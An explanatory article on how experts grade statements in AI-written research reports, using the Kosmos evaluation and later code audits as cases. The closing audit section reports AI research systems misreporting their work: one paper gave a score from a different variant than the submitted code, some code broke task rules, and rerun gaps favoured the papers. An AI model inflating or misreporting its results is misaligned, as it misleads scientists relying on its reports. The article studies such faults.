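# How experts grade the accuracy of statements in AI-written research reports

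## How an AI system produces a research report, and what it means to grade one

Expert grading of statements measures how far people can trust the research reports that AI systems write. Evaluators sample statements from the reports, and scientists who know the field, called graders, check each one and mark it right or wrong. A statement, which many papers call a claim, is one sentence or short passage that can be marked this way. The accuracy rate is the share of statements marked right.

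The reports come from systems that combine tasks that researchers used to do separately. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that read the literature, form hypotheses, plan and run experiments and analyse data, using each round of results to decide what to do next. One is Kosmos, which the San Francisco company Edison Scientific released in November 2025. Kosmos is a good case to study because the company published the graders' instructions along with the result. *OpenScientist* (2026) presents a similar, open-source system that investigates biomedical questions set by scientists.

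### One run of Kosmos

A run starts when a scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective written in ordinary language. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the AI system of that name, describes seven case studies, including one on the brains of 17 mice. In an earlier experiment, researchers had switched on nerve cells that lower body temperature in 11 of the mice. Six of these cooled down, five stayed in a warm enclosure, and the remaining six mice served as controls. Only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brain tissue, and the objective was to find metabolic changes that might explain the protection.

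From there the system works in cycles, and the scientist cannot intervene between cycles. In each cycle, the system launches up to ten tasks in parallel and gives each one to an agent, a language model that can use tools and work through many steps. Data analysis agents write and run code in a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code next to its output. Literature search agents find and read papers. The record of one agent's work on one task is called a trajectory.

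In the mouse run, the data analysis agents compared the groups and found the largest changes in the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Levels of the raw ingredients had fallen and levels of the finished nucleotides had risen. That fits "salvage", in which cells recycle old parts instead of making new ones. A literature agent then found papers that describe salvage as an energy-saving response to cold and to lack of oxygen. A later analysis tested whether the cells were instead making nucleotides from scratch, by looking for correlations between the nucleotides and the starting materials for that process. It found no strong correlations, and the final report gave salvage as the explanation.

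What carries over from one cycle to the next is a structured store called the "world model". A language model can only take in so much text at once, far less than hundreds of trajectories produce, so Kosmos puts a summary of each task's output into the store and draws on the store to propose the next tasks. (In a later engineering post, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, describe the world model rather differently, as the system's predictions of how experiments will turn out.)

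Once the system rates the objective as complete, it writes three or four reports, each about one discovery. A report contains about 25 statements, based on eight or nine trajectories. Every statement cites either a notebook or a paper.

A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analysis trajectories and 36 literature trajectories, which together involve 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The run produces three or four reports, each drawing on eight or nine trajectories, so the reports use only about 24 to 36 of the roughly 200 trajectories.

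People still influence the final report. Mitchener and colleagues report that the results of preliminary runs depended on how someone had pre-processed the data. In a case study on Alzheimer's disease, the team found that the discoveries after cycle 8 formed a more coherent narrative than those after cycle 35. They wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier version, and the system generated the final report from these and the trajectories of all 35 cycles.

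### Why graders mark single statements

An average run comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about four months of full-time work, if each paper takes 15 minutes and each notebook takes two hours, as Mitchener and colleagues assume. That is too much to check by hand, so evaluators have to pick something smaller.

An expert can read the finished report and score it as a whole. Some evaluations do this, but a high score doesn't always mean that the report is accurate. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses eight dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. One is whether descriptive claims match the evidence, but others include clear writing, valid formatting and whether all the required figures appear. *PseudoBench* (2026) is a benchmark of how AI research agents fuel pseudoscience. Under its rubric for the experiments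 section, the judge scores whether the section is complete and "paper-like", and must ignore whether the conclusions are valid. A report could therefore get full marks for that section even if every conclusion were false. This is sensible if the concern is convincing nonsense, but the score doesn't help a reader who wants to know what to believe.

Expert review of whole papers can be more thorough. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, combines expert reviews with an audit of each paper against its underlying files, because AI-written papers can cite sources that don't exist or describe methods that differ from the code.

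Even a careful reviewer will have trouble grading a report that mixes right and wrong claims, and a single sentence can contain both. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public radiation-biology data. One was that the activity of two genes before irradiation predicts how breast cancer cells respond to it. They compared each gene's correlation with those of 10,000 random genes. For CDO1 the correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. For OGT it was 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did as well, so there was no reason to single OGT out. A single mark for the whole hypothesis would therefore have been wrong about one of the genes.

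Good prose makes this problem worse because, as Nusrat and Nusrat warn, a fluent explanation can hide weak evidence. Another of the three hypotheses, which Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, linked cells' capacity for DNA repair to their response to radiation. The evidence came from four cell lines, and about three quarters of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. A grader who has to test one sentence against data is less likely to be swayed by the explanation around it.

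Grading single statements also shows where the errors are and gives a score with a clear meaning, the share of checked statements that are correct. But every statement counts equally, so a report with 24 correct details and one false main finding scores 96%. Some questions can't be answered by checking single statements, which is presumably why Mitchener and colleagues also asked academic groups to read whole reports, count the valuable findings and rate their novelty and depth.

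### Three things "accurate" can mean

For example, a system might receive a table of measurements from 60 lakes and report that "lakes with more zinc have fewer snails", citing notebook 14.

A reader opens notebook 14 and finds a strong negative correlation between zinc and snail counts, so the statement matches its source. A grader who has never seen the notebook analyses the same table and cannot reproduce the result. She finds no relation, because the notebook replaced every missing snail count with zero. Biologists then survey 200 other lakes and find that zinc-rich lakes do have fewer snails, so the statement is true of the world, although the system had no good grounds for it.

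The answers can also differ in the other direction. Even if the notebook had handled the missing counts properly and the grader had confirmed the correlation, both could still be wrong about lakes in general. The field crew might have happened to visit the zinc-rich lakes in winter, when the snails were buried in the mud.

Researchers use the term "attribution" for whether a statement matches its source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents, notes earlier work showing that people can judge attribution reliably. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) did this kind of check, comparing AI-written manuscripts with the actual code and results to look for misread results, wrong descriptions of methods and inaccurate citations. It did not assess whether the manuscripts were good enough for a conference.

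Traceability, meaning that each statement links to the code or paper it came from, makes this check possible. Edison emphasized this property, and Rodriques and Hinks (2025) call the reports "fully auditable at all times" in *Kosmos*, the company's launch announcement. But a link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the statement. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) distinguishes two measures. Provenance coverage is the fraction of claims that a reader can trace along a complete path to a source, and provenance soundness is whether the cited source supports the claim. If Kosmos works as described, its reports have complete coverage, but their soundness still has to be checked.

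Sources can also support a statement only partly. In a case study from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), the experimental records supported a claim about a whole system's performance but could not show what each component contributed. A sentence crediting one component for that performance would have had a valid link but not enough evidence.

When an AI system answers questions using retrieved documents, the documents it cites may not be the ones that shaped the answer, because passages it retrieved but did not cite can also influence the output (*ProvenAI*, 2026). If the same is true of research reports, a list of citations could look sound and still omit sources that influenced a statement.

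The Kosmos evaluation mostly addressed the other question, whether an independent person can reach the same result. Its graders did not get the original code or the cited papers, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. This is the harder test, and it stops a grader from simply accepting a flawed notebook. But when a grader refutes a statement, the notebook may have been wrong or the report may have misdescribed a correct notebook, and the accuracy rate does not distinguish between the two.

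Truth about the world is harder still to establish, as the mouse run shows. Kosmos's estimates of how much the top 15 molecules had changed agreed almost perfectly with the original researchers' (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the dataset contained molecule levels from only one moment, and only measurements over time could show which pathway was active. Mitchener and colleagues therefore accept that the system's case against new synthesis is not definitive. Another expert using the same dataset could not have settled the question either.

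Closing it takes new experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and only partly answers the question. When Kosmos launched, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that laboratory tests of some of its discoveries were still under way.

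### Three types of statement

Mitchener and colleagues sorted their statements into three types, because how a grader can check a statement depends on what supports it. Invented examples about the lakes can illustrate each type.

A data analysis statement is based on a computation using the dataset given to the system. An example is "Across the 60 lakes, snail counts fell as zinc levels rose." A grader with the same dataset can repeat the computation.

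A literature statement is about what published research has found, such as "Laboratory studies have found that zinc slows the growth of young snails." The grader can't check this against the lake data and has to read the papers.

An interpretation statement explains what results mean, often by combining analyses with papers. An example is "Zinc keeps snail numbers down by stunting the young." The Kosmos paper also calls this type "synthesis". Neither the table nor any one paper is enough to establish whether such a statement is true. The Kosmos graders had to assume the results were correct and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from them, so an interpretation based on a false result could still pass.

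Reports tend to combine the three in one paragraph, and a reader may not notice where the evidence ends and the interpretation begins. The epidemiology study with the eight-part rubric addresses this at the writing stage by confining interpretation to labelled blocks and allowing no new numbers outside them.

### The headline result, and what has changed since

The graders marked 79.4% of 102 statements, from three representative Kosmos reports, as supported.

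The launch announcement restated this result as "79.4% of its conclusions are accurate", which is a stronger claim than the graders tested. The sample includes correlations and background facts as well as conclusions. The interpretation statements, the closest to what most people would call conclusions, were much less accurate, at 57.9%.

These figures come from the second version of the paper, dated 5 November 2025, and Edison has since rebuilt the system. By May 2026 White and colleagues were calling the original "Legacy Kosmos". They had moved the world model into a persistent agent that writes its own code, discusses the approach with the scientist and responds to feedback as it works. A scientist who can correct the agent midway might well end up with a more accurate report, or might steer it towards an answer they already liked. The 2025 grading tested the old system, which took one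 prompt and then worked alone, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

The same post announced a paper in *Nature* on the principles behind Kosmos. This appears to be the paper on Robin, an earlier system from FutureHouse, the organisation that Edison grew out of. Clinical Laboratory International reported its publication that month. The paper is not a published version of the evaluation, though it is easy to mistake for one.

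In July, White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026) wrote in *Announcing Edison Advances* that Edison Scientific wants to understand how to assess AI scientists and what mistakes they make. The company's *Benchmarks* page lists two sets of research tasks for testing AI systems, one updated in October 2026, but no new grading of statements from Kosmos reports.

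## Choosing, classifying and marking the statements

Before grading starts, the people running any evaluation of this kind, including the Kosmos one, have to decide which reports to use, which sentences to take from them, what to show the graders and what to do when a grader is undecided. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the accuracy rate even if the reports stay the same.

### Picking the reports

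Mitchener and colleagues took their 102 statements from three reports that they call "representative", but they do not say how they chose the reports. They probably had many to choose from, because Rodriques and Hinks wrote at the launch that the team often runs Kosmos several times on one objective to sample different lines of research. If someone read the candidates before picking three, the choice may have favoured the better reports.

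The examples in the paper give some idea of what the graders saw. Most come from the experiment on cooled mice, but they concern membrane fats and two small molecules, betaine and carnosine, rather than the nucleotide finding. One is about peptides studied in breast cancer and heart tissue, so it probably comes from a different run.

The number of statements in the three reports is unclear. If an average report has about 25, three should have about 75, which is fewer than the 102 the graders saw. Either these reports were unusually long, or "report" here means the whole output of a run, since Mitchener and colleagues also use the word that way. If it means the whole output, the three had roughly 225 to 300 statements, and the graders saw between a third and a half of them.

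The abstract describes the graders as "independent scientists". The paper credits ten co-authors, including Hinks, who works at Edison, with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output, but it's unclear whether this means marking statements or rating whole reports. It's also unclear how many graders marked each statement. If only one did, nobody can work out how often two graders would have disagreed. According to Rodriques and Hinks, Benjamin Chang led the design of both the report generation and the evaluations. That isn't unusual for a company's technical report, but it means that people who knew what a statement was supposed to say helped prepare it for grading.

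*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about how its material was selected, so readers can see which way the choices might have biased the sample. The study used deep research reports, which are long, cited reports that an AI system writes by searching and combining sources, without analysing new data. Each expert was a PhD student who wrote six questions in areas where they had already published. Three AI systems generated two reports each, and the expert kept the one from each system that they felt most confident about verifying. This sample isn't neutral either, because the researchers wanted questions that AI systems were likely to get wrong, and the experts may have avoided the reports that were hardest to check.

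### Extracting the statements

Reports contain headings, transitions and opinions as well as findings, so the evaluator has to decide which sentences to grade. Huang and colleagues leave out sentences with no checkable fact, such as research questions, plans for future work, value judgements and speculation about what a technique might achieve.

Without this step, graders end up marking things that can't be right or wrong. Huang and colleagues looked at 90 sentences from an older dataset, ExpertQA, where their automated checker disagreed with the human mark. They judged 14 of the sentences uncheckable, although the annotators had marked all 14 "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect". One was a suggestion that the user narrow a question by time period or location.

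Mitchener and colleagues do not describe such a filter. It would matter most for interpretation statements, which often propose possible explanations. For example, Kosmos presented a change in membrane fats as a mechanism that "could help preserve membrane function", and a grader refuted the statement. Another evaluator might have excluded it as speculation. Interpretation statements had the lowest accuracy of the three types, so excluding more of them would probably have raised the overall accuracy rate.

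### Assigning a type and making each statement readable

The Kosmos team then assigned each statement to one of the three types. The type determines how graders check a statement, so borderline cases matter. For example, a report on the 60 lakes might say, "The sudden drop in snail numbers above a certain zinc level points to a toxic threshold." That sentence contains both a computed result (the sudden drop) and an inference (the toxic threshold). If the evaluator classifies it as data analysis, the grader plots the counts and refutes the statement if they show a gradual decline. If the evaluator classifies it as interpretation, the grader has to assume that the sudden drop is real, and the inference looks reasonable. Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether a second person checked the types.

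A sentence can also lose its meaning when an evaluator takes it out of the report. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about DeepFact, notes that a sentence may depend on the text around it, or may compare findings in a way that no single source does. For example, Factcheck-Bench, another dataset that Huang and colleagues re-examined, marks "Lawson was first established in 1975" as true. This is right for the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store from 1939.

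An evaluator can deal with this by showing the grader the whole report or by rewriting the sentence. Huang and colleagues keep each sentence word for word and let the expert jump to its place in the report. The Kosmos graders also had the report, but the team tried to make each statement understandable on its own and added a summary of the context to interpretation statements.

At least one statement still needed the report. It gives a correlation between betaine and carnosine that fell from 0.910 to 0.744 after controlling for another molecule, but doesn't specify which mice. (Another example suggests that it was the cooled ones.)

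Rewriting can also remove a fault that the grader should have caught. In the mouse experiment, researchers switched on nerve cells in two groups, but only one group cooled down. If a report said that a molecule "rose in the treated mice", an editor who changed "treated" to "cooled" would be deciding which group the system meant, and the grader would mark a clearer sentence than the one in the report. How much the Kosmos team rewrote is unknown.

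### Drawing the sample

Mitchener and colleagues tell the graders in their instructions that the statements are a random sample. If every statement had the same chance of selection, the share marked Supported is a fair estimate for the reports sampled, though not necessarily for other Kosmos reports.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, wanted experts to focus on sentences that mattered and were likely to be wrong, because a deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable sentences and a hard one can take hours to check. They sampled 40 sentences per report, in two steps.

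The first step uses a five-point scale of importance, from claims that the whole report depends on (5) to irrelevant ones (1). The example allocation draws 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. In a sample of 40, that is 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0 sentences, respectively.

The second step uses an automated checker, which flags sentences that look unsupported. Within each level, an unflagged sentence has a weight of 1 and a flagged one has a higher weight, ρ. The chance of drawing a sentence is its weight divided by the total weight of its level. If a level has 20 sentences, five of them flagged, and ρ is 3, the total weight is 5 × 3 + 15 = 30. The first draw then has a 50% chance of landing on a flagged sentence, compared with 25% in a simple random draw.

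Grading every sentence a checker flags, plus a random sample of the rest, is a sensible way to find errors, but the share of errors in the sample won't match the share in the report. Suppose the checker flags 20 of a report's 100 sentences. Twelve of the flagged sentences are wrong and so are eight of the other 80, so the report's error rate is 20%. An evaluator who grades all 20 flagged sentences and a random 20 of the others will find about 14 errors in 40, or 35%. To estimate the error rate of the whole report, she has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the report: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

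Excluding sentences in which the researchers had planted errors, 27.0% of the sentences in DeepFact's test set were unsupported. The Kosmos graders refuted 20.6% of their statements. These figures don't show that Kosmos is more accurate than deep research systems, since the 27.0% comes from sentences picked partly because they looked wrong.

A random sample can miss the most important statements. If the Kosmos graders saw a third of the statements, any given main finding had a two-in-three chance of being left out.

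### Hiding the evidence

The graders read the report as a PDF and received the dataset, but not the code or cited papers. But their instructions were not to look through the "hyperlinked citations", which suggests that the links were still in the PDF and that the blinding relied on graders not clicking them.

The graders read the report's argument and saw its figures before marking its statements, and the instructions made clear that an AI system had produced it. A grader who has just read a persuasive report may look for analysis that confirms it, while one who distrusts AI may look for analysis that contradicts it. An evaluator could test for these biases by mixing in statements from human-written papers on the same data, but Mitchener and colleagues do not mention doing so.

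(The instructions also contained a small error. They listed six mice in the group kept warm, when there were five. Anyone who opened the data file would probably have noticed.)

Huang and colleagues left the citations in the sentences because they wanted experts to check each sentence against the wider literature, not only its cited source. In later rounds, the experts also saw verdicts from AI checkers, without knowing how reliable each checker was. The researchers hid known-answer statements among the others to test the experts.

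### Marking, and what happened to Unsure

A Kosmos grader could mark a statement Supported, Refuted or Unsure. For data analysis statements, Unsure meant that the grader didn't know how to do the analysis, that the results were unclear or not statistically significant, or that the statement was ambiguous or lacked key information.

These marks can be useful in themselves. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 480 people labelled images of digits and could answer "unsure". The experiment included that option because of earlier evidence that it helps identify difficult or ambiguous items, which also tend to be hard for models.

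Mitchener and colleagues treated Unsure as a temporary mark. They reviewed each Unsure verdict to find out whether the grader had been unable to do the analysis or the statement was malformed or incomplete. If the statement was the problem, they clarified it or added information, then asked the grader for a definite verdict.

They do not explain what they did when the grader couldn't do the analysis or got an unclear result. But all 102 statements in the final count must have had a definite mark, because the smallest groups that could produce the published rates for the three types (85.5%, 82.1% and 57.9%) have 55, 28 and 19 statements, which add up to exactly 102.

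This procedure could have raised the rate. Clarifying a malformed statement repairs it, and the people who did this could look up what the system had actually found, while an ordinary reader of the report sees only the malformed version. A grader who has to choose may also give a plausible statement the benefit of the doubt.

It could equally have pushed the rate down. A vague statement is hard to refute, and clarifying it may make it specific enough to be wrong. A grader who finds too little evidence may decide "not supported" is the safer verdict. That may have happened with the statement about membrane fats. The grader's explanation ends, "We just don't have enough information", which sounds like Unsure, but the grader marked it Refuted. In another case, the grader found a correlation that was not significant (p ≈ 0.3) and marked the statement Refuted, although the instructions list insignificant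 results as a reason for Unsure.

The size of the effect depends on how many marks began as Unsure, which Mitchener and colleagues do not report. The final count was 81 Supported and 21 Refuted. For example, if 12 of the 102 marks began as Unsure and all 12 became Supported, the graders had originally marked 69 of the other 90 as Supported, or 76.7%. If all 12 became Refuted, the original figure was 81 of 90, or 90%.

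The final marks don't reveal how many statements began as Unsure. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices between two options cannot, on their own, reveal how many were really ties, and the same algebra applies here. Let q be the final share of statements marked Supported, u the share that began as Unsure, and a the fraction of those that ended up as Supported. Then graders marked q − au of the statements Supported from the start and 1 − q − (1 − a)u Refuted. Any value of u fits the published result as long as neither share is negative. With q = 0.794 and a = 0.5, u can be anything from 0 to 0.41. At the upper end, graders would at first have been unsure about 42 statements and refuted none.

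Forcing graders to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree when they agree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates all the answers a rater would endorse from the one they pick when they can give only one. Two graders might both think that either Supported or Refuted is a reasonable label for a statement, but pick different ones.

The label Refuted is also ambiguous, because it can mean either "the evidence shows that this is false" or "the evidence doesn't show that this is true". In the main text, Mitchener and colleagues define it as the grader's own analysis or search producing a different result, but in the instructions for literature statements, it means that the literature does not support the statement. Other evaluations use separate labels for the two meanings. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026)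 has "contradicted" and "not supported", and Huang and colleagues have "contradictory" and "inconclusive", although they combine the two when scoring automated checkers. Someone deciding whether to rely on a report needs to know whether the 21 refuted statements were false or just unproven.

### Statements with several parts

Research reports are full of sentences that make more than one claim, and evaluators have different rules for them.

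Huang and colleagues fail a whole sentence if any part of it is contradicted or inconclusive. The Kosmos rule for literature statements is more lenient. A statement fails if any part is obviously wrong, but if some parts are supported and others are inconclusive, the grader may mark it Supported. A third option, used in the health study, is to split the sentence into "atomic" facts, each a single piece of information, and mark them separately.

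The invented sentence "Zinc slows the growth of young snails, reduces the number of eggs that adults lay and builds up in their shells" makes three claims. In this hypothetical example, the literature clearly supports the claims about growth and eggs, but studies of shells conflict. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical ten-sentence report with four sentences like this one and six short, correct sentences that each make one claim.

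| Rule | Result for the zinc sentence | Score for the sentence | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fails, because one part is inconclusive | 0 of 1 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Lenient | Can pass, because no part is obviously wrong | 1 of 1 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Atomic parts | Two parts pass and one does not | 2 of 3 (67%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |

The same report scores 60%, 78% or 100% even when evaluators agree about the evidence. The order of the scores can change too. If the literature showed that zinc does not build up in shells, the sentence would fail under both the strict and the lenient rule, but it would still score 67% if the evaluator split it up.

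Splitting a sentence shows which part is wrong, but it gives long sentences more influence on the total and can lose the connection between the parts. If the report had said that snails lay fewer eggs because zinc slows their growth, both halves could be true even if slower growth was not the cause. Huang and colleagues chose whole sentences partly because imperfect splitting introduces errors.

When they tested their checker on Factcheck-Bench, however, they followed earlier researchers instead of using the strict rule. They counted "partially supported" claims as true and left out "not supported" ones, so scores on the two datasets reflect different standards.

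The lenient rule also leaves a lot to the individual grader's judgment. One Kosmos statement was that carnosine has specialized roles at the cell membrane in binding metals and removing certain reactive molecules. The grader agreed that carnosine binds metals, but doubted that it has a specialized role at the membrane, found little evidence that it removes those molecules, and marked the statement Refuted. Another grader following the same instructions could have considered the last two points merely inconclusive and marked the statement Supported.

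## Checking data analysis statements by repeating the analysis

Mitchener and colleagues told the Kosmos graders to check data analysis statements by writing their own analysis of the same data in Python and judging whether it supported "the central idea behind the claim". The numbers didn't have to match exactly. Each grader submitted a mark, an explanation and the notebook containing the analysis.

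Some tolerance is necessary because two correct analyses of the same table rarely give exactly the same numbers. One analyst might take logarithms of the measurements, and another might leave out an extreme value. But under the rubric, the grader has to decide what the central idea is. Suppose a report on the 60 lakes states that snail counts halved wherever zinc doubled, and the grader finds that they fell by a tenth. The statement passes if the grader takes the central idea to be that snails decline as zinc rises, but fails if the grader takes it to be that zinc has a large effect.

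### Two statements from the mouse experiment

Mitchener and colleagues give one example of a data analysis statement that a grader supported and one that a grader refuted.

The supported statement concerns betaine and carnosine. Their correlation dropped from 0.910 to 0.744 when Kosmos controlled for a third molecule, D-xylitol, and according to the report, it was then no longer significant (p = 0.149). To control for D-xylitol, an analyst removes the variation in betaine and carnosine that D-xylitol predicts, then correlates what is left. The grader got exactly the same coefficients and p-values.

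The p-value also fits the number of mice in the experiment. The standard test converts a correlation r into a statistic t = r√(d / (1 − r²)). When the analyst controls for one other variable, d is the number of animals minus three. With six mice, d is 3, t is 1.93 and p is 0.149.

The arithmetic is right, but six mice are too few to establish whether D-xylitol accounts for the link. A rough 95% confidence interval for the controlled correlation runs from −0.40 to 0.98, which includes both zero and the original 0.910. The grader was still right to mark the statement Supported, because the rubric only covers whether repeating the analysis gives the same result.

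The refuted statement was that, in the mice in the warm enclosure, the proportion of certain membrane fats (PUFA-PC) was "very strongly and significantly negatively correlated with carnosine". The grader found a weaker negative correlation that was not significant (p ≈ 0.3), and thought the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

Mitchener and colleagues do not explain how that happened, but the analysis may have mismatched the mice. The fats and the water-soluble molecules came in separate files, so an analyst had to match each mouse's fat measurements with its carnosine level. Suppose five mice have carnosine levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and fat proportions of 3, 4, 5, 2 and 1, in arbitrary units. The correlation is −0.6, with p ≈ 0.28. If a notebook swaps the fat values of the first and third mice, the proportions become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the correlation becomes −1. Rerunning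 that notebook would give −1 again, but a grader who started from the original files would have a good chance of matching the mice correctly.

With only five mice in the warm group, p ≈ 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.59, which isn't small. The grader's analysis therefore doesn't show that the fats and carnosine are unrelated, and insignificant results normally count as Unsure. Refuted is still defensible because the statement included a claim of significance, which the grader's test contradicted. If the report had stated only that mice with more carnosine tended to have less of these fats, the right grade from the same analysis would have been Unsure.

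### Four ways to check an analysis

An evaluator can check a statement without writing a fresh analysis by rerunning the system's code, reading it or testing the statement on new data. Each check misses errors that another can catch.

Rerunning the original code is usually the easiest way to repeat an analysis. It shows whether the program produces the reported number, and it exposes misquoted results, missing files and results that change with every run. But if the code is faulty, rerunning it will give the same wrong answer.

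Reading the code can reveal the fault, such as a line that replaces missing snail counts with zero, but the reader has to notice that line among tens of thousands. She also sees the system's choices before making her own, and may accept a questionable one because it looks reasonable.

Repeating an analysis independently avoids carrying over mistakes in the original code, so it can expose errors such as when Kosmos miscalculated a solar cell's fill factor, a measure of its quality, from raw electrical measurements. For the published run, the researchers gave Kosmos their own table of values and told it to use the table by default wherever its calculated values differed.

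The grader still depends on the wording of the statement. Mitchener and colleagues note that Kosmos tends to invent unorthodox measures, which are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. A grader who can't see the code may have to guess how the system calculated such a measure, and a wrong guess could lead her to mark a correct statement as refuted.

The statement can also carry earlier choices into the new analysis. In the Alzheimer's case study, Kosmos reported that the average level of ten proteins from the scaffolding around cells fell along an estimated timeline of the disease, and that the decline became 3.47 times as fast at a certain point. The team had its data analysis agent test this statement in five separate analyses, all of which strongly supported it. However, the statement listed the ten proteins, which an earlier analysis had picked for how closely they tracked another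 protein, fibronectin, so the five repeats did not test that choice. They also came from the same agent, which could make the same mistake each time.

New data can reveal problems with the original measurements. In a case study on ageing, Kosmos found that certain neurons in mice become less active in making flippases, proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. Mitchener and colleagues saw a smaller decline in another research group's dataset. They think this is partly because the other group measured gene activity in whole cells, not just in their nuclei. When new data give a different result, it can be hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new samples are just different.

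The table applies the four checks to invented faults in the report on the lakes.

| Fault | Rerun the code | Read the code | Fresh analysis | New lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report misquotes the notebook's result | Finds it | Finds it if the notebook shows its output | Finds it if the error is large | May find it |
| The notebook replaces missing counts with zero | Misses it | Finds it if the reader notices the line | Finds it | May find it |
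| The system tests 40 pollutants and reports only the one that looks significant | Misses it | Finds it if the other tests are in the record | Misses it | Probably finds it |
| The field crew visited the zinc-rich lakes in winter | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the new crew visits every lake in the same season |

Selective reporting is hard to catch because the selected result is real. For example, Nusrat and Nusrat tested random genes and found that many did at least as well as the gene OGT. Recomputing the correlation for OGT would not have revealed this.

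*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a system that modifies a published machine-learning method for up to 50 rounds and stops when a version beats the original, which makes lucky results more likely. The developers acknowledge that some of the improvements may be luck and might not carry over to other datasets.

### Why competent analysts disagree

When a grader's analysis contradicts the report, the report isn't necessarily wrong. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on football players and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means skin colour makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

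The teams chose which other variables to control for, and they used 21 different combinations. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread of results, and neither did the analysts' ratings of the quality of each other's work.

If the AI system were one of the 20 teams that found a significant effect, and the grader were drawn at random from the other 28 teams, the grader might not reproduce the result. Nine of those 28 teams did not find a significant effect, so the chance of this is 32%, even if nobody has made a mistake.

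That is probably too pessimistic for Kosmos. Silberzahn and colleagues asked an open question and left most of the analysis choices to the teams, while the statement about betaine and carnosine specifies the two molecules, the control variable and the result. A precise statement is easier to reproduce, so a system could raise its accuracy rate by describing its methods more fully, even if its analyses were no better.

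For comparison, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur et al., 2024) examined 110 human-written papers from leading economics and political science journals. Over 85% of the results could be reproduced from the original data and code. About a quarter of the papers had coding errors, and about 70% of the results held up under alternative analyses.

The Kosmos graders reproduced 85.5% of the data analysis statements, which looks like the same rate as for the journal papers, but the match may well be a coincidence. The Kosmos graders wrote new code, which is a harder test than rerunning existing code but probably an easier one than trying alternative analyses to look for weaknesses in a result. Many of the Kosmos statements are also simple correlations, while the journal papers mostly report carefully argued main findings.

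Simple errors are common in papers written by people too. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2016 study that used the tool statcheck to recompute about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers from the statistics printed with them. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistent p-value.

### Audits that rerun and read the code

Evaluators can find out whether an error began in the analysis or in the write-up if they have the code, which the Kosmos graders did not have.

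In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, including their own system of the same name. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as how to send data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. Each problem has an official scoring program, so the auditors could compare each paper's score with a definite answer.

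The "Chain-of-Evidence" audit has four parts. To verify the paper's score, the auditors use a language model to extract it from the paper, then run the submitted code through the scoring program five times. The paper passes if its score is within 1% or three standard deviations of the average, whichever is wider. Language models also look for code that breaks the rules of the task and compare the paper's method section with the code. A paper can leave out details, but it fails if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm. The last part checks whether the cited papers exist.

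| System | Score reproduced | Code broke the rules | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware. AI Scientist-v2 is designed to train machine-learning models, so the auditors had to rewrite many of its instructions to make it work on these problems. They attribute most of its rule-breaking to this mismatch and advise against comparing it with the other systems on the last two columns.

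A paper can fail the score check for different reasons. AI Scientist-v2 sometimes misreported its results by giving a score from elsewhere in its search instead of the score of the code it submitted. In one case, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper gave 25.39, which came from a variant that the system had built for a side experiment. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they needed files that were missing when the auditors ran them, which looks more like a packaging problem than misreporting.

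The auditors confirmed 22 score failures in all, including some from the problem that the table leaves out. In 13 of them, the paper and the code measured the same thing but gave different values. Nine of these differences were 5% or less and could be random variation, but they consistently made the paper look better than the rerun.

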